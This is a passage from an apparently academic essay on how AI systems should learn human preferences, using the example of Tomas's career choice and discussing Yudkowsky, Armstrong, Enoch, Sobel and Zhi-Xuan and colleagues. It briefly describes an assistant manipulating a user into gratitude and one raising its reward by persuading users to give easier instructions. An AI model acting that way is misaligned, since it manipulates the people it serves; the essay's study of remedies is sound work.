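Perhaps the person should decide which of their desires count. Yudkowsky's definition includes the condition that our wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the AI has to ask whether the person wants a desire included before it works out what the person's volition is. This respects the person more than a procedure chosen by a philosopher would, but the reflection still starts with a question, and the answer may depend on how the AI words it.

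In Tomas's case, a system might ask whether he would rather begin with his family's experience or with the good he could do for others. It could describe the same choice as one between fear of debt and gratitude to a surgeon. If he has no settled view about how to reflect, the wording may help determine how he chooses to do it, and through that his career.

It is also not enough for a person to approve of the procedure after going through it. Whether Tomas thinks first about the debt or about his friend, he may later believe that the order he followed made him face the most important fact. A manipulative procedure could also pass this test by making the person grateful for it, as Alice's assistant did.

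Stuart Armstrong has tried to use preferences about preferences without making them decisive. In a 2019 research agenda, he proposes building a utility function from the partial comparisons that people make in their own heads, such as imagining two outcomes and finding one worse. A preference about preferences can then raise or lower the weight of an ordinary one. For example, a person's envy would count for less if they wished they weren't envious. Where a person has no view about how to combine their preferences, a default procedure combines them. Armstrong aims for an adequate result and doesn't claim it is the only correct one.

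This is more realistic than waiting for perfect reflection, and it uses information that a learner would otherwise discard. But people may construct their preferences about preferences too. If asked whether he wants fear to decide his career, Tomas will probably say no, which counts against the bank. He will probably also say no if asked whether he wants to ignore what happened to his parents, which counts in favour of the bank. Both questions concern the same consideration, so a learner that asked only one would adjust its weight in the direction that question suggested.

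It is also unclear why the higher-level preference should take priority. Some people want to be less envious, but others want to care less about their friends so that they can work harder, and in their case we might trust the affection more than the wish to weaken it.

Armstrong had earlier shown how a series of approved changes can go wrong. In a 2013 post, he imagined wanting to be more altruistic. His improved self extends this concern to animals, the next to all living things, and a later one to every object, since no boundary seems principled. The final version notices that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks, and decides to destroy all life. The first self would be appalled by this decision, even though each self chose the next. Letting the first self veto the result would prevent this, but it would be as restrictive as ParetoUD.

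### Reflection as a way of making values

A more radical reply accepts that reflection partly creates people's values rather than only uncovering them. On this view, Tomas has no preference for one career, even a hidden one, until he has thought the matter through, and we should ask whether he thought well. Gregory and colleagues took a similar position when they defended surveys by appealing to the quality of the process.

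The reply has to explain what makes one process better than another. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch raised this problem for every account that bases value on idealized desires. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a good battery helps the watch track it. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be right, and a new battery would achieve nothing. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for them, there seems to be no independent fact that better-informed desires could track. Enoch concluded that most such accounts have no good reason to move from actual desires to idealized ones, but he exempted those that openly revise the ordinary idea of value.

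Sobel's 2009 article answers that information helps because it shows people what the options would be like. It compares reflection to a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The testers cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry each time and vary the order, in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first taste. They can do all this without knowing which flavour ought to win.

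That is a good reason to correct Tomas's beliefs about bankers' hours or doctors' training. It also supports trying more than one order, but this works for ice cream because the effect of the toothpaste wears off. What Tomas considered first changed what he was looking for in a career, and the change lasted. Undoing it would mean removing the idea of a career that he had just formed, and it is hard to say what he would then use to judge the options.

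The idea of accurate understanding therefore justifies some standards of good reflection, such as true information and, where possible, first-hand experience. These standards can rule out a route on which Tomas wrongly believes that doctors are badly paid. They may still allow both routes in the table. If they do, the choice between them is his, and no fact about his idealized self determines it.

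This limits what a learner can do for Tomas. Predicting the result of reflection is a shortcut only if reflection would reveal something already fixed. If reflection creates the preference, simulating a year of his thinking shows only what one possible Tomas would come to prefer after following a line of thought the system chose. The actual Tomas may find the result useful as advice, but he hasn't done the thinking that would have made the preference his.

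### The values and reasons behind preferences

Instead of improving people's preferences, a system could examine what those preferences are based on. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are constructed from values and reasons and should not be the basic target for AI. They propose a three-stage model of decisions. A person first evaluates the options by separate concepts, such as health or beauty. The person then weighs these evaluations against one another in a way that depends on the context, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, the person acts on whatever ranking results.

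In this model, both versions of Tomas think the bank offers more security and that medicine does more good. They differ only at the second stage, in how they weigh security against doing good. A learner that recorded the evaluations separately would find them stable on both routes, and would also have his reasons for preferring whatever he chose. That could help it with new options. For example, both versions might want a secure hospital post with a good salary.

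The evaluations alone do not determine which of the original offers is better, however, because a reward function also requires the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and say that some choices have no best answer. One example is someone who must either stay in a democracy at serious risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They would represent such a person's preferences with several separate scores, or with a range, to show that the options remain unranked.

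On one view, informed preferences are only a partial solution. A system can work out what people would want if they had better information or thought harder, which covers changes that come from learning. It doesn't cover "genuine value change", where someone adopts a new way of life or gradually drifts into different tastes. The later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, and more information won't help the system decide which to follow.

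They propose aligning a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant instead of with the user's preferences. Such an assistant admits that it may not know what the user wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the user make an informed choice without deciding for them which is best. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them. They also propose that the people affected should agree on the standards for each kind of AI system.

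Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest a way to remove the assistant's stake in the user's answers. Suppose its reward depends on the state of the world, s, and the current context, c, such as the user's instructions. An assistant that adds up its reward over time is maximizing

R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

The assistant can raise this total by persuading the user to give instructions that are easier to carry out. Armstrong and colleagues found the same fault in the child who picks the convenient parent. The proposed remedy is to give the assistant preferences only between sequences of events in which the same contexts occur at the same times. It would then try to carry out each instruction well but have no preference about which instructions it received. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it remains unclear how to build such an assistant at scale. If someone did, it would have no motive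 to steer Tomas towards the bank, though its questions could still do so by accident.

If standards for assistants are drawn from people's views, those views may also depend on wording. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers who use RLHF already collect judgments of this sort, about whether a reply is helpful or harmless, and studies of raters have found that those judgments can be unstable. Still, a general rule about how assistants should behave is a better subject for collective reflection than Tomas's career is. People with opposed interests can argue about the rule in advance, which is closer to Druckman's mixed groups than a private conversation with a chatbot is. They might well agree that an assistant should tell Tomas about both considerations, warn him first that the order could affect his conclusion, and let him choose which to discuss first.
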